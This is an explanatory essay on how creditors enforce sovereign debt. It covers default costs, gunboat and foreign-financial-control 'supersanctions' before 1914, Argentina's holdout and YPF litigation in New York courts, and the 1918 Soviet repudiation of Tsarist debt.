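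Fernando Broner, Alberto Martin and Jaume Ventura argued in 2010 that the resale of bonds can stop a government from paying domestic banks while defaulting on foreigners. If everyone expects the government to pay only residents, a bond with a face value of 100 is worth 100 to a resident and nothing to a foreigner. Foreigners are therefore eager to sell, and residents compete to buy, which pushes the price towards 100. By the time payment is due, the foreigners have their money and the government can default only on its own residents.

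This protection works only if residents have enough cash to buy the bonds and the market stays open. A government could close the market, or pay only those residents who already held bonds on some earlier date. The protection also does not help a foreign government that has made a loan it cannot resell. The state can also default on everyone and then compensate its banks, as Greece did in 2012, though this is hard to do quickly and accurately in a crisis.

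Domestic bondholders can also protect themselves through politics. According to the "democratic advantage" thesis, a ruler who answers to a parliament finds it harder to default because creditors have influence there. *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type* finds that, among countries that borrow on the international bond market, democracies receive better credit ratings than comparable autocracies. But voters who own no bonds may prefer default to higher taxes, as happened in several American states in the 1840s. Whether democracy helps creditors therefore depends on who holds the debt and who would pay the taxes.

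### What default has cost

Sandleris reviews estimates of defaulters' losses, mostly in emerging and developing countries between 1970 and 2010. They give little support to the idea that lenders exclude a defaulter for good. With Gaston Gelos and Ratna Sahay, he examined 101 defaults between 1980 and 2000, using records of individual bonds and bank loans to find when each government next borrowed. The average wait was four years after defaults in the 1980s and two years after those in the 1990s. These averages leave out governments that had not yet borrowed again. A later study that included them found that a defaulter had a 50 per cent chance of borrowing again within four years, but that those still shut out after six years usually waited much longer. After both countries defaulted in 1982, Turkey could borrow again at once, while the Dominican Republic waited more than twenty years.

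Defaulters also pay more for new loans, but not for long. Eduardo Borensztein and Ugo Panizza studied 31 emerging markets from 1997 to 2004. In the first year after a default, the interest premium on a government's bonds was about 4 percentage points higher than in calm periods. The difference fell to 2.5 points in the second year, which was no longer statistically significant, and then disappeared. For 1880 to 1914, Marc Flandreau and Nathan Sussman found an increase of only 0.9 points, which also faded fast. Larger haircuts lead to higher borrowing costs afterwards, according to Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch, though Sandleris considers even these effects fairly small.

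The losses in output look more serious. In a sample of up to 83 countries between 1972 and 2000, Borensztein and Panizza found that default was associated with annual growth 1.2 percentage points lower. Another study estimated 0.6 points, or 2.2 when the default coincided with a banking crisis. It is hard to tell how much of this the default caused, because average growth fell before the default. Across the 76 defaults Sandleris tabulates, it fell from 3.1 per cent three years before the default to 1.1 per cent the year before and −0.5 per cent in the year of the default. Either people cut back because they expected a default, or the same shock caused both the recession and the default.

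To test whether creditors punish defaulters through trade, José Vicente Martínez and Sandleris took the trade expected between two countries given their size and distance, and looked for a further drop after a default. A defaulter's total trade fell by about 3.2 per cent a year for five years, or nearly 16 per cent altogether. The decline was concentrated in trade with countries that had lent it nothing, whereas punishment by creditors should have reduced trade with their own countries most. Sandleris adds that there were 116 defaults on private creditors and 269 on official ones in the thirty years before the study, and that it is hard to name a single case of substantial, open trade sanctions.

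This counts against the idea that default leads to sanctions, but less clearly against the idea that the threat of sanctions leads states to repay. In the bargaining model, the two sides always reach a deal before creditors carry out the threat. The model is less able to explain long defaults in which the two sides went years without a deal and creditors still did little to disrupt the country's trade.

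The evidence from foreign investment is more mixed. Miguel Fuentes and Diego Saravia found that after a default, direct investment fell substantially from the countries whose lenders had suffered but rose from other countries. The rise is puzzling if every investor takes default as a sign that the government is untrustworthy.

The clearest evidence for the domestic costs of default comes from data on lending. Gennaioli and his co-authors found, in data from 1980 to 2005, that lending to the private sector fell by 8.6 per cent after a default, and by more where banks held more government debt. Carlos Arteta and Galina Hale found that foreign credit to private firms was more than 20 per cent below its usual level while the government renegotiated its debt, and stayed low for over two years after the settlement. Sandleris concludes that damage to domestic bondholders and bad news about the economy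 have been the main costs of default in recent decades, ahead of sanctions and lost access to credit.

All these figures come from governments that defaulted, many of them probably because they expected to survive the consequences. A government that faced much worse consequences would have paid, and so would not appear in the data. The averages therefore probably understate how strongly fear of the consequences deters other governments from defaulting.

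### A state that needs no loans and fears no sanctions

In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, a state that will never need to borrow again stops paying as soon as a repayment exceeds any new loan on offer. Few governments are in that position. All large borrowers have to replace old debt each year, but this alone does not make them dependent on lenders, because a default would cancel that debt. A state depends on lenders if its taxes do not cover its spending apart from debt payments, or if it may one day face a war or disaster that its savings could not cover. Even a small chance of such an event gives it some reason to repay.

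Bulow and Rogoff would expect a state to default even if it might need money later, provided that it can save in the meantime and nobody can seize its savings. Under their bargaining formula, creditors also collect nothing if they cannot disrupt the state's trade (s = 0) or if the state gains nothing from trade (p = 1).

If a default would also damage a state's reputation in other dealings, the state keeps paying for as long as it wants foreign investors, suppliers or allies who would take the default as a warning. It could still want these long after it stopped wanting to borrow. Creditors who rely on the state's character are in a weaker position, because the state built its repayment record while it had other reasons to pay. They would learn whether it pays without those reasons only after the reasons had gone.

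Only the domestic theory predicts that a powerful state will repay even if it needs nothing from foreigners. In this theory, the state pays because its own banks, pensioners and voters hold the debt, and foreign creditors are repaid too as long as the government cannot default on them alone. Foreigners who hold ordinary bonds can protect themselves by selling to residents, but a foreign government cannot do this with a direct loan. A very rich state might also be able to default on everyone and fully compensate its own people, which would leave even foreign bondholders with little protection.

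## Collecting debts by force and foreign financial control

Before 1914, if the creditors of a weak state got their own government to help, it could send warships or make the debtor hand over part of its tax system to foreigners who would pay the bondholders first. Later creditors have lacked this remedy. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2005), in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment*, call both measures "supersanctions". These measures come closer than anything since to the penalties that the sanctions theory of repayment assumes.

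### How foreign control worked

Foreign financial control usually began with the loan contract. To sell its bonds at a better price, a borrower pledged particular revenues to the lenders, such as port duties, a salt tax or railway earnings. The pledge gave lenders little protection as long as the state's own officials collected the money, because a government in trouble could spend it on something else.

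After a default, the debtor's ruler, normally under pressure from the creditors' governments, would issue a decree placing the pledged revenues under a foreign commission. The commission collected the taxes with its own staff or had local officials pay the proceeds directly to it. It then paid the bondholders and passed any surplus to the treasury. Customs duties suited this arrangement well because most came in at a few ports that a small staff could run and a warship could reach.

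Tunisia, the first case, missed payments in 1867, when its debt service exceeded its tax revenue. France wanted sole control of the commission, but Britain and Italy objected, so the three countries shared it. In 1881 France took over Tunisia.

### Egypt, 1876 to 1882

Egypt was a largely self-governing province of the Ottoman Empire under a hereditary ruler, the khedive. Khedive Ismail borrowed in London and Paris to build roads, bridges and canals, and later to pay the interest on earlier loans. By the time he took out his largest loan, £32 million in 1873, he had pledged almost all of the state's general revenues. He raised another £4 million in 1875 by selling his Suez Canal shares to Britain, but defaulted the following April. On 2 May 1876, according to *Mısır’da İflas ve Finansal Kontrol* (2024), France, Italy and Austria led the creation of the Caisse de la Dette Publique, an international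 office for paying Egypt's foreign debts.

The London Stock Exchange blocked the first plan for reorganising the debt. George Goschen, a British member of parliament, and a French negotiator, Joubert, then worked out another. The Victorian Web describes their plan, which turned £17 million of debt into preference stock, backed by railway and harbour revenues, and £59 million into a "unified" debt at 7 per cent. Interest on the unified debt alone came to more than £4 million a year. The British government stayed out of the scheme and even refused to nominate the Englishmen who were to help run it.

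Egypt probably could not have paid on these terms. Mitchener and Weidenmier put its debt at about ten times its annual tax revenue, so interest at 7 per cent would have taken about 70 per cent of that revenue. The government declared itself insolvent in 1879, and Ismail lost his throne the same year. In 1880 another international commission drew up the Law of Liquidation, which cut the interest on the unified debt to 4 per cent. According to the reference series Country Studies, the law let the government keep half of its revenues and sent the rest to the Caisse. Anger at foreign interference helped to create a nationalist movement led by an army officer, Ahmad Urabi. Order broke down, and Britain occupied the country in 1882 after the murder of several Europeans.

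The occupation served the bondholders well. Within about a decade, Egypt's debt had fallen to five times its tax revenue, and the government could borrow at about half its previous interest rate. The railway network grew fourfold. But Egypt did not regain control of its budget before the First World War. Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer, ran its finances for the British. Cromer wrote in *Modern Egypt* that bankruptcy forced reluctant Egyptian ministers to abandon the Sudan.

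### The Ottoman Public Debt Administration

The Ottoman government itself had partly defaulted in October 1875. Six years later the sultan issued the Decree of Muharrem, which was formally a domestic law but in effect an agreement with foreign creditors. It ceded certain revenues to a new body, the Ottoman Public Debt Administration. These included the salt and tobacco monopolies and taxes on stamps, spirits, fish and silk. A council of bondholders' representatives, supported by their governments, ran the administration. Its agents collected the revenues and used them to pay the bondholders.

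In this case, creditors needed control of only some of the taxes. No foreign power occupied the empire, which kept its own government and army. Investors came to see its bonds as much safer. Mitchener and Weidenmier calculate that the extra interest on Ottoman bonds over British ones fell from 6.9 to 1.8 percentage points. The empire could borrow again in London, and the arrangement lasted until the First World War.

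### Venezuela and the Dominican Republic

Venezuela lost control of its ports for a few months rather than decades. A revolution that began in 1898 destroyed much foreign property, and the government stopped paying its debts. When President Cipriano Castro refused to deal with foreign claimants, Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded the ports of La Guaira and Puerto Cabello in December 1902, and German ships shelled a fort. Castro gave way in February 1903, agreeing to arbitration, in which an outside tribunal decides what a debtor owes, and setting aside 30 per cent of the two ports' customs revenue for foreign claims. Mitchener and Weidenmier estimate that the blockade had by then reduced the country's trade by about 30 per cent.

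Seven more countries joined the three blockading powers in demanding a settlement, according to History Today's *The 1902 Blockade of Venezuela*. In 1904 a tribunal at The Hague ruled that the three had the right to payment before the governments that had not used force, including the United States.

The American government feared that the ruling would encourage more European expeditions. In December 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt announced what became known as the Roosevelt Corollary. Under this policy, the United States would intervene in nearby countries that failed to keep order or pay their debts, so that European governments would have no reason to.

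Roosevelt first applied the policy to the Dominican Republic, which had defaulted four times since 1872. In 1905 American officials took over its customs houses as a receivership, an arrangement in which an outsider collects a debtor's income for its creditors. They gave 45 per cent of the duties to the Dominican government and sent the other 55 per cent, less the costs of collection, to a New York bank for the creditors. The United States governed the whole country from 1916 to 1924.

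### What the supersanctions study found

Mitchener and Weidenmier count 43 defaults by 25 countries between 1870 and 1913. Twelve of the defaults, or 28 per cent, led to military pressure or foreign financial control. These twelve accounted for 40 per cent of the defaulted debt, and the measures lasted 11 years on average.

In six other cases, private creditors took over railways or land. Peru's bondholders, for example, received the state railways for 66 years, along with land and guano, the bird droppings that Peru exported as fertiliser. These deals did little to restore the countries' credit. Three of the six countries defaulted again within a decade, and none raised much new money in London.

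Supersanctions appear to have done more. The study measures how much more a country's bonds yielded than British government bonds, in percentage points, before and after the measure:

| Debtor | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | Roosevelt Corollary | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| Egypt | British control | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Greece | International commission | 16.9 | 7.6 |
| Guatemala | Roosevelt Corollary | 13.7 | 8.9 |
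| Nicaragua | Roosevelt Corollary | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Ottoman Empire | Debt administration | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Venezuela | Roosevelt Corollary | 16.3 | 2.8 |

The average fell from 13.5 to 5.0 points. Part of this drop may reflect a general fall in the interest that investors demanded from risky countries, so Mitchener and Weidenmier also subtracted the spread on the bonds of Chile, which paid its debts throughout. After this adjustment, the average drop was still more than 7 points.

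These figures probably exaggerate the effect of force. The study calculates a bond's yield by dividing the promised interest by the price. A bond that promises 6 a year and trades at 30 because the state has stopped paying has a yield of 20 per cent on this measure, although its holder receives nothing. Any credible settlement would raise the price and lower the yield, with or without force. A better test would compare these countries with similar defaulters that settled without coercion.

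The prices of new bonds are more informative, because they show what investors thought when they handed over fresh money. Mitchener and Weidenmier estimate the chance of default, p, that would make an investor indifferent between a foreign bond and a British one:

R × (1 − p) − 100 × p = B

R is the return the foreign bond offers, B is the return on the British bond, and the 100 represents the loss of the entire principal. If the foreign bond offers 10 per cent and the British one 3 per cent, p is 6.4 per cent. Across five countries, the average implied chance of default fell from 4.3 to 1.6 per cent after a supersanction. The implied chance rose slightly in Nicaragua, which had just fought a war. The estimate rests on only 42 bonds, most of them from Greece and the Ottoman Empire.

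The countries in the study were in default for 47 per cent of the period before the measures and for almost none of the period afterwards. Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic offer a rough comparison of methods. Both defaulted again after ceding railway assets to private creditors, but paid reliably after the United States stepped in. Costa Rica's good record covers barely two years, however, because the study ends in 1913. Only Egypt, Greece and the Ottoman Empire, which spent many years under foreign control, borrowed large amounts in London afterwards.

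### Whether creditors relied on force

Tomz, whose work on reputation is based on the same history, argues that creditor governments generally did not use or threaten force on behalf of bondholders. He attributes the Venezuelan blockade to claims for injuries to foreigners and their property, and regards the unpaid bonds as secondary. Kaplan's *From Gunboat to Trading-Floor Diplomacy* (2013) presents the same blockade as a way of collecting debts.

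Tomz also looks for signs that force influenced lending. If it had, investors should have avoided countries that their own governments could not coerce, and debtors should have paid militarily strong creditors more reliably than weak ones. He finds neither pattern. Interest rates in 1872 instead reflected borrowers' repayment records. Countries with a good record paid around 5.5 per cent, while past defaulters and new borrowers paid more than 8 per cent.

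A good deal of evidence supports his view of governments' motives. Mitchener and Weidenmier themselves say that creditor powers typically intervened where the debtor had strategic or military importance. In the 1860s Barings, then the world's largest provider of trade credit, asked the British government to make Guatemala pay its long-overdue debts. The government refused, and did not threaten Guatemala with gunboats until 1913. Britain also avoided getting involved in Egypt's debts in 1876, and invaded only after the disorder of 1882.

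The bond market's reaction to the Roosevelt Corollary suggests that investors valued force when a great power clearly committed to using it. In *Empire, Public Goods, and the Roosevelt Corollary*, Mitchener and Weidenmier found that the bond prices of countries in the American sphere rose by an average of 74 per cent in the year after the announcement. Ahmed, Alfaro and Maurer (2010), in *Lawsuits and Empire*, found a large, lasting fall in the perceived risk of bonds from countries around the Caribbean, but no such pattern for Brazil or Argentina, which were outside American control.

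Force therefore seems to have made debts safer in a limited group of countries that a great power wanted to control anyway. It cannot explain why investors lent so much to other countries. Weidenmier (2004), in *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment*, similarly argued from the American Civil War that gunboats could support only a small amount of lending.

### The Drago doctrine and the end of armed collection

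During the Venezuelan crisis, Argentina's foreign minister, Luis María Drago, wrote to Washington that no state should use force to collect another state's public debt. He warned that armed collection would lead to the occupation of territory in the Americas, which the United States had long opposed. States would still owe their debts under his principle, which became known as the Drago doctrine.

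The Hague peace conference of 1907 adopted a weaker version, a convention in which governments agreed not to use armed force to recover contract debts owed to their nationals. The promise did not apply if the debtor state refused or ignored an offer of arbitration, blocked agreement on its terms, or disobeyed the award. The convention also did not cover claims for injury or destroyed property, such as many of those against Venezuela, because these were not contract debts. Argentina signed the convention, but the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists no Argentine ratification.

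Hinrichsen's *When Nations Can't Default* calls 1907 a watershed for sovereign debt, but debt collection by force or foreign financial control continued after that year's convention. Four of the twelve supersanctions came later, in Costa Rica, Nicaragua, Liberia and Guatemala, and the United States took over Haiti's customs houses in 1915.

The First World War put the main European creditor powers on opposite sides, and the Great Depression ended American enforcement. Control of a customs house can stop a government from diverting its revenue, but it helps little when trade collapses and there is less to collect. Ahmed and colleagues describe how American advisers let Bolivia suspend interest payments in January 1931, after its revenue had fallen by 28 per cent. In October the American administrators of the Dominican Republic's finances let it default too. Enforcement had also become expensive.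 American marines fought insurgents in Nicaragua until 1933, and the United States governed Haiti until 1934.

Creditors later turned to the IMF, lawsuits and voting clauses in bonds, but *International Financial Architecture and Sovereign Debt Crisis Resolution* (2025) argues that the outcomes have stayed very similar.

### Why force worked only on weaker states

Every state that faced a supersanction was much weaker than the powers behind its creditors. The Ottoman Empire was the largest, but it relied on European lenders and could not have fought the combined European powers. Weakness did not always lead to intervention. Argentina, Brazil, Portugal and Spain all defaulted during the period but are not among the twelve cases. None of the 25 defaulters was a great power, so the study cannot show how creditors would have responded to a default by one. Allied troops entered Russia after the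 1917 revolution but failed to recover the tsars' debts.

A debtor that is stronger than its creditors' governments has little reason to fear this kind of collection. No government could blockade its ports without unacceptable losses, and the debtor may be able to retaliate. It can pledge a tax or the profits of a state company to its lenders, but the pledge adds little security if its own officials still collect the money. Private lenders would also struggle to find a government to act for them, since the great powers seldom used force for bondholders, even against weak states, unless they had reasons of their own. Creditors of a strong state have to rely on its need for credit or trade, its domestic politics, or any property that foreign courts can seize.

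## Suing a state: Argentina and the holdout creditors

Creditors became able to sue states in foreign courts only in the second half of the twentieth century, long after the great powers had stopped collecting debts by force. Argentina's creditors spent fifteen years in those courts, winning many judgments but collecting almost nothing until a New York judge put pressure on the state without seizing any of its property.

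### How lenders gained the right to sue

American courts once treated foreign governments as wholly immune. From 1952 the State Department recommended immunity for a government's public acts but not its business dealings. It advised the courts case by case, however, and sometimes gave way to diplomatic pressure. Congress ended this practice with the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, which left the decision to judges. Britain passed a similar law two years later.

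Lenders mostly use two of the exceptions to immunity in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which is printed in the U.S. Code's *Jurisdictional Immunities of Foreign States* (2011). The first applies when a state has waived its immunity, and the state can withdraw that waiver only as its terms allow. The second covers suits over commercial activity that is closely enough connected to the United States, including commercial acts abroad that have a direct effect in the United States.

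Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, judges decide whether a state's activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. A government's purchase of boots for its army is commercial because private buyers purchase boots too. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Argentina's issuing of bonds was commercial, because companies also issue bonds. Suits over tsarist and imperial Chinese bonds still failed. The Act does not cover American states, which have their own immunity.

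The bonds Argentina sold under a 1994 agreement were governed by New York law. Argentina also accepted the authority of New York's courts and waived immunity from lawsuits and seizure of its assets as far as the law allowed.

### The gap between winning and collecting

The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) explained that, under the Act, a creditor with a judgment can seize a foreign state's property only if the property is in the United States, the state uses it for commercial activity there, and a further exception applies, such as a waiver. A government may own almost nothing that an American court can seize if it keeps its dollars in its central bank, where they have extra protection, and leaves exporting to separate companies.

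Argentina defaulted at the end of 2001, during a banking crisis and a deep recession. The defaulted bonds totalled more than $100 billion, according to the legal news service JD Supra. Argentina could not have paid them in full at the time, since its output fell by about a tenth the following year.

In 2005 the government offered new bonds worth 25 to 29 cents for each dollar of the old ones. It warned investors that any bonds they kept might stay in default indefinitely, according to the law firm Cadwalader. Parliament reinforced the warning with the "Lock Law", which barred the government from reopening the offer or settling with anyone who refused it. Investors exchanged about three-quarters of the debt. In 2010 parliament suspended the law for a second exchange on similar terms, which brought the total exchanged to more than nine-tenths.

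The remaining holdouts included Italian pensioners and American hedge funds. The most persistent was NML Capital, an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott Management, which had bought much of its debt cheaply after the economy collapsed. NML brought eleven suits in New York and won them all. By June 2014 Argentina owed it about $2.5 billion, and no creditor had managed to collect on a judgment by seizing assets.

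By this time the problem was Argentina's willingness to pay. Its economy had recovered strongly, and in 2006 the government had repaid its entire $9.5 billion debt to the IMF ahead of schedule. Yet parliament renewed the moratorium on the old bonds every year. According to Jones Day's *In Brief* (2012), it had made the bonds and any judgments on them unenforceable in Argentina.

NML therefore searched for property abroad. In October 2012 it persuaded a court in Ghana to detain the *Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship, in the port of Tema. The judge accepted that Argentina's waiver of immunity covered the ship. Argentina refused to post the $20 million bond that would have freed the ship and went to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In December the tribunal ordered the ship's release because warships are immune. NML got nothing from the detention, which had kept the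 ship in port for about eleven weeks.

### The equal-treatment injunction

NML had more success with a clause that lawyers call *pari passu*, Latin for "on an equal footing". In it, Argentina had promised that its payment obligations on the old bonds would rank at least equally with its other foreign debt. Many lawyers thought such a clause only barred a state from giving other lenders a higher legal rank. NML argued that paying the new bondholders in full and the holdouts nothing also broke the promise.

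Judge Thomas Griesa agreed, and in February 2012 he ordered Argentina to stop paying one group without the other. The appeals court upheld the order in October, relying on Argentina's conduct as a whole, especially the Lock Law. It said that a state does not breach such a clause every time it pays one creditor and not another.

The Second Circuit's *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (2013) explains that whenever Argentina paid some percentage of what was due on the exchange bonds, the order required it to pay the suing holdouts the same percentage of what was due to them. Only a few months' interest was due on the exchange bonds at a time, but the default had made the holdouts' entire principal payable at once, along with years of interest. If Argentina paid one interest instalment in full, it also had to pay the holdouts about $1.33 billion.

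Argentina's lawyer told the appeals judges that the country "would not voluntarily obey", but it needed intermediaries to pay the exchange bondholders. It sent the money to the Bank of New York Mellon, which passed it through registered owners and clearing systems to the investors' own banks. An American injunction also binds anyone who knowingly helps the defendant violate it, so the Bank of New York Mellon and the clearing systems could be liable if they passed the money on. The order did exempt banks that only relayed a transfer.

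Argentina objected that the order violated its immunity. The judges replied that the order didn't seize any property and that Argentina could pay with whatever money it liked. Argentina also objected that the order was unfair to the exchange bondholders, who had already accepted heavy losses. The judges answered that the prospectus had warned these bondholders that lawsuits might interfere with their payments. They also upheld Griesa's finding that Argentina could afford to pay both the exchange bondholders and the holdouts.

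In August 2013 the Argentine government proposed letting exchange bondholders swap their bonds for new ones governed by Argentine law and payable in Buenos Aires, outside the scope of the order. Griesa blocked the plan, calling it "an apparent attempt to evade" his rulings, according to Jones Day's *Sovereign Debt Update* (2013).

### The 2014 default and the 2016 settlement

On 16 June 2014 the Supreme Court declined to review the injunction. *Implications of the Argentina Debt Litigation for Foreign Sovereign Immunity* (Ropes & Gray, 2014) describes this decision as opening the way to a default. Argentina sent the Bank of New York Mellon $539 million for the next interest payment, but the bank could not pass it on. The grace period ran out on 30 July, and Argentina defaulted again, this time on the exchange bonds.

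The government said it could not settle because a clause in the exchange bonds entitled their holders to any better offer that it voluntarily made to the holdouts before the end of 2014. That may explain the delay in July, but not why Argentina still had no deal a year after the clause expired. President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner had promised never to pay the "vulture funds", and the talks made real progress only after Mauricio Macri succeeded her in December 2015.

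In February 2016 Macri's government agreed to pay the four largest funds $4.65 billion, or 75 per cent of their full claims including interest. Parliament repealed the Lock Law. In April Argentina sold $16.5 billion of new bonds, used more than $9 billion of the proceeds to pay holdouts, and got the injunction lifted.

NML received about $2.28 billion. The economists Martín Guzmán and Joseph Stiglitz, who criticised the deal, estimated that its bonds had cost about $177 million, which implies a return of nearly thirteen times its outlay before legal costs. It made this much because it had bought at crisis prices and could pay lawyers for years. Investors who had bought the same bonds at full price in the 1990s and held out did far less well, though still better than under the 2005 offer. Some bondholders are still in court, and SMU's *Petitions and applications docketed on July 16, 2026*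 (2026) includes a filing from Argentine holders of defaulted bonds.

### What the lawsuits cost debtors

The rulings gave economists a rare chance to separate the effects of a default from those of the recession around it, because a New York judge's reading of a bond clause gave investors no new information about how Argentina's economy was doing. Benjamin Hébert and Jesse Schreger studied market movements around the rulings between 2011 and 2014. They inferred the probability of default from the price of insurance against it, and found that a rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the value of Argentine companies' shares by about 6 per cent and the currency by about 1 per cent.

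This is some of the best evidence that default itself harms an economy, and the estimated harm is large. But the default was unusual because Argentina had money to pay and was in open conflict with a foreign court. Share prices also reflect what investors expected for large listed companies, which may differ from what happened to the economy as a whole.

Argentina was an extreme case of a wider rise in creditor lawsuits. Julian Schumacher, Christoph Trebesch and Henrik Enderlein collected well over a hundred suits that creditors brought against defaulting governments in American and British courts between 1976 and 2010. Such suits accompanied fewer than a tenth of debt crises in the 1980s but about half by the 2000s. The economists also found that states with pending suits borrowed less on foreign bond markets, since a creditor may be able to intercept the money from a new bond sale or the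 payments on the new bonds. They see this as support for the sanctions theory. This sanction is much weaker than a blockade, but private creditors can impose it without their government's help, provided the debtor wants to use foreign markets.

### Collective action clauses

Argentina's 1994 bonds required each holder's consent to change the payment terms, so a majority could not bind NML. A collective action clause lets a large majority, often 75 per cent by value, accept new terms for everyone. Such clauses became standard in New York-law bonds after 2003, and the appeals judges cited them as one reason the Argentine case was unlikely to recur.

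The early clauses applied to one bond at a time, which made it easier for holdouts to block a deal. If a state needs 75 per cent approval to restructure a $400 million bond, a fund with slightly more than $100 million of it can block the deal. If the bond trades at 30 cents on the dollar, that stake costs about $30 million. In 2012, holdouts blocked Greece's offer this way on several of its foreign-law bonds. Newer clauses, common since 2014, can count votes across many bonds together. With a pool of $40 billion, a fund would need more than $10 billion of bonds to stop a deal.

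In 2020 Argentina restructured about $65 billion of foreign-law bonds. The bonds' collective action clauses bound most of the creditors who voted against the deal, and 99 per cent of the debt was exchanged. Such clauses help only a state that can make an offer most of its creditors will accept, so they are no use to a state that repudiates its debts and offers nothing.

### The YPF shareholders' suit

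Argentina's largest recent case concerned shares in the oil company YPF. When Argentina privatised YPF in 1993, it reassured investors by having the company's bylaws amended to require the government, if it ever took back control, to offer to buy out the other shareholders at above the market price. In 2012 the government took 51 per cent of the shares from the Spanish company Repsol and made no such offer. The deputy economy minister, Axel Kicillof, told the Senate that the requirement was a "bear trap" and that it would be "stupid" to comply.

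Repsol eventually settled for $5 billion. Petersen had bought about a quarter of YPF's ordinary shares with loans that it was repaying out of YPF's dividends, and it went bankrupt when the dividends stopped. Burford Capital, a firm that finances lawsuits, paid €15 million for the right to 70 per cent of whatever Petersen won, and later acquired the claims of a smaller shareholder, the hedge fund Eton Park.

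In 2018 the appeals court ruled that Argentina had no immunity, because the duty to make an offer was commercial even though the taking of the shares was a sovereign act. In 2023 Judge Loretta Preska awarded the shareholders $16.1 billion, nearly half of it interest. The award equalled about 45 per cent of Argentina's national budget for 2024. She later ordered Argentina to hand over its YPF shares in payment.

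The appeals court reversed the award by two votes to one on 27 March 2026. The Second Circuit's *Petersen Energía Inversora et al. v. Argentine Republic* (2026) gives two reasons, both based on Argentine law. The first is that bylaws set rules for running a company and do not create promises that let one shareholder sue another for damages. The second is that, even if they did, Argentina's expropriation law bars lawsuits by outsiders that "impede" an expropriation, which the majority took to include a claim of this size. José Cabranes, the dissenting judge, would have deferred to Preska's ten years of work on the case.

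According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *$16 billion judgment against Argentina reversed*, the reversal is hard to reconcile with the 2018 decision. The court let the shareholders sue in 2018 because it considered the dispute commercial, but later ruled against them because it considered the dispute part of an expropriation.

The full appeals court refused a rehearing in June. MercoPress' *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026) reports that Preska vacated her judgment in October. The shareholders had asked the Supreme Court on 30 September to take the case, and Argentina filed its opposition on 2 December. The justices are due to discuss the petition on 8 January 2027 and could answer on 11 January, according to Perfil's *Juicio por YPF* (2026). Sebastián Maril, an analyst who follows the case, thinks they are more likely to ask for the American government's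 opinion first, which would delay a decision until about June.

Burford also filed a $14.4 billion claim in September at the World Bank's centre for arbitrating disputes between investors and states. Such cases usually take five to ten years, according to Perfil's *Argentina le pidió a la Corte de EE.UU. que no revise* (2026). Even if Burford wins, it may not be paid. The centre ruled against Argentina in 2017 over its seizure of the airline Aerolíneas Argentinas, and Argentina is still fighting a $390 million American judgment that enforces the award. American courts did not allow the creditor to pursue Argentine assets until this year.

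### Why governing law decides the outcome

The bondholders and the YPF shareholders both sued Argentina in the same courts and overcame its immunity. The bondholders had a contract under New York law, which the Argentine parliament could not change, so the Lock Law only strengthened their case. YPF's bylaws were under Argentine law, and the country's existing expropriation law, from 1977, was enough to defeat the shareholders. According to M24Digital's *YPF* (2026), Argentina now argues that investors had known since the 1993 prospectus that local law governed the bylaws.

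The injunction also depended on payments passing through firms that were afraid to defy an American court. It did not cover Argentina's peso debt, because the equal-treatment promise applied only to foreign-currency debt.

A state that borrows at home under its own law avoids nearly all these difficulties. Holders of US Treasury bonds can sue the American government for breach of contract in federal court only because Congress has consented to such suits, and Congress can change the law on which the claim depends. The Treasury pays its bondholders through the Federal Reserve, which no foreign judge can order to stop. A creditor could sue in another country and try to seize American commercial property there. But the United States has not waived its immunity in its bonds, and the judge would normally apply American law, including any changes Congress had made, to decide whether the United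 States owed anything.

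## The Soviet repudiation of Tsarist debt

When the Bolsheviks cancelled the old regime's debts in February 1918, courts abroad still treated foreign states as immune from suit, so people who had lent to Tsarist Russia had none of the legal remedies that Argentina's holdouts later used. Yet over the next two years, investors in Paris paid, on average, more than half of face value for the bonds, which should have become almost worthless.

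### Who had lent to the Tsar

France was by far the largest foreign lender. Oosterlinck (2004), in *Why Do Investors Still Hope?*, cites estimates that foreigners held about half of the Russian government's debt in 1913, and that 40 to 45 per cent of the debt was held in France. In 1919, 1.6 million French citizens registered their claims with the French government. Russian securities made up about 4.5 per cent of all private wealth in France.

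The French government wanted Russia as an ally against Germany, so from the 1890s it helped sell Russian bonds to the public. It urged banks to support Russia, and the banks sold the bonds to small savers through their branches. The Russian finance ministry bribed French newspapers for friendly coverage. The bonds also paid well. A 5 per cent bond that Russia sold in Paris in 1906 at 88 per cent of its face value yielded about 5.7 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent on French government bonds.

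After war broke out in 1914, France and Britain lent Russia the money to keep paying interest, so French bondholders grew used to their own government backing the debt. Russia also borrowed heavily from its own people and from Allied governments, above all Britain. By early 1918 it owed about 60 billion roubles, including 16 billion to foreigners, according to *Frozen Russian Assets as a Vulture Fund Target*, an analysis by the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec.

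### The 1905 warning and the 1918 decree

Lenders had received a warning in December 1905. During that year's revolution, the St Petersburg Soviet, a council of workers' delegates, joined several socialist parties in issuing a "Financial Manifesto". It urged people to withhold taxes and withdraw their savings in gold, and declared that the revolutionaries would not repay loans the Tsar had raised while fighting his own people. The police arrested the council's members the next day. Four months later Russia raised 2.25 billion francs abroad, more than half of it in France, by selling the 5 per cent bond of 1906.

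Buyers of the 1906 bond charged extra interest for the risk. By the formula that Mitchener and Weidenmier apply to other bonds of the period, this extra interest implied about a 2.5 per cent chance of total loss each year, or roughly one in four over twelve years. The Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917 and cancelled the bond in its twelfth year.

The Bolshevik decree, adopted on 3 February 1918 and published five days later, annulled all loans contracted by "the governments of the Russian landowners and bourgeoisie". It also annulled those governments' guarantees of other borrowers' debts, and all foreign loans "without exception". The Bolsheviks argued that the people did not owe money that others had borrowed to oppress them, a position close to the later doctrine of odious debt. Bonin (2018), in *Les emprunts russes sur la place de Paris*, considers the repudiation exceptionally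 radical.

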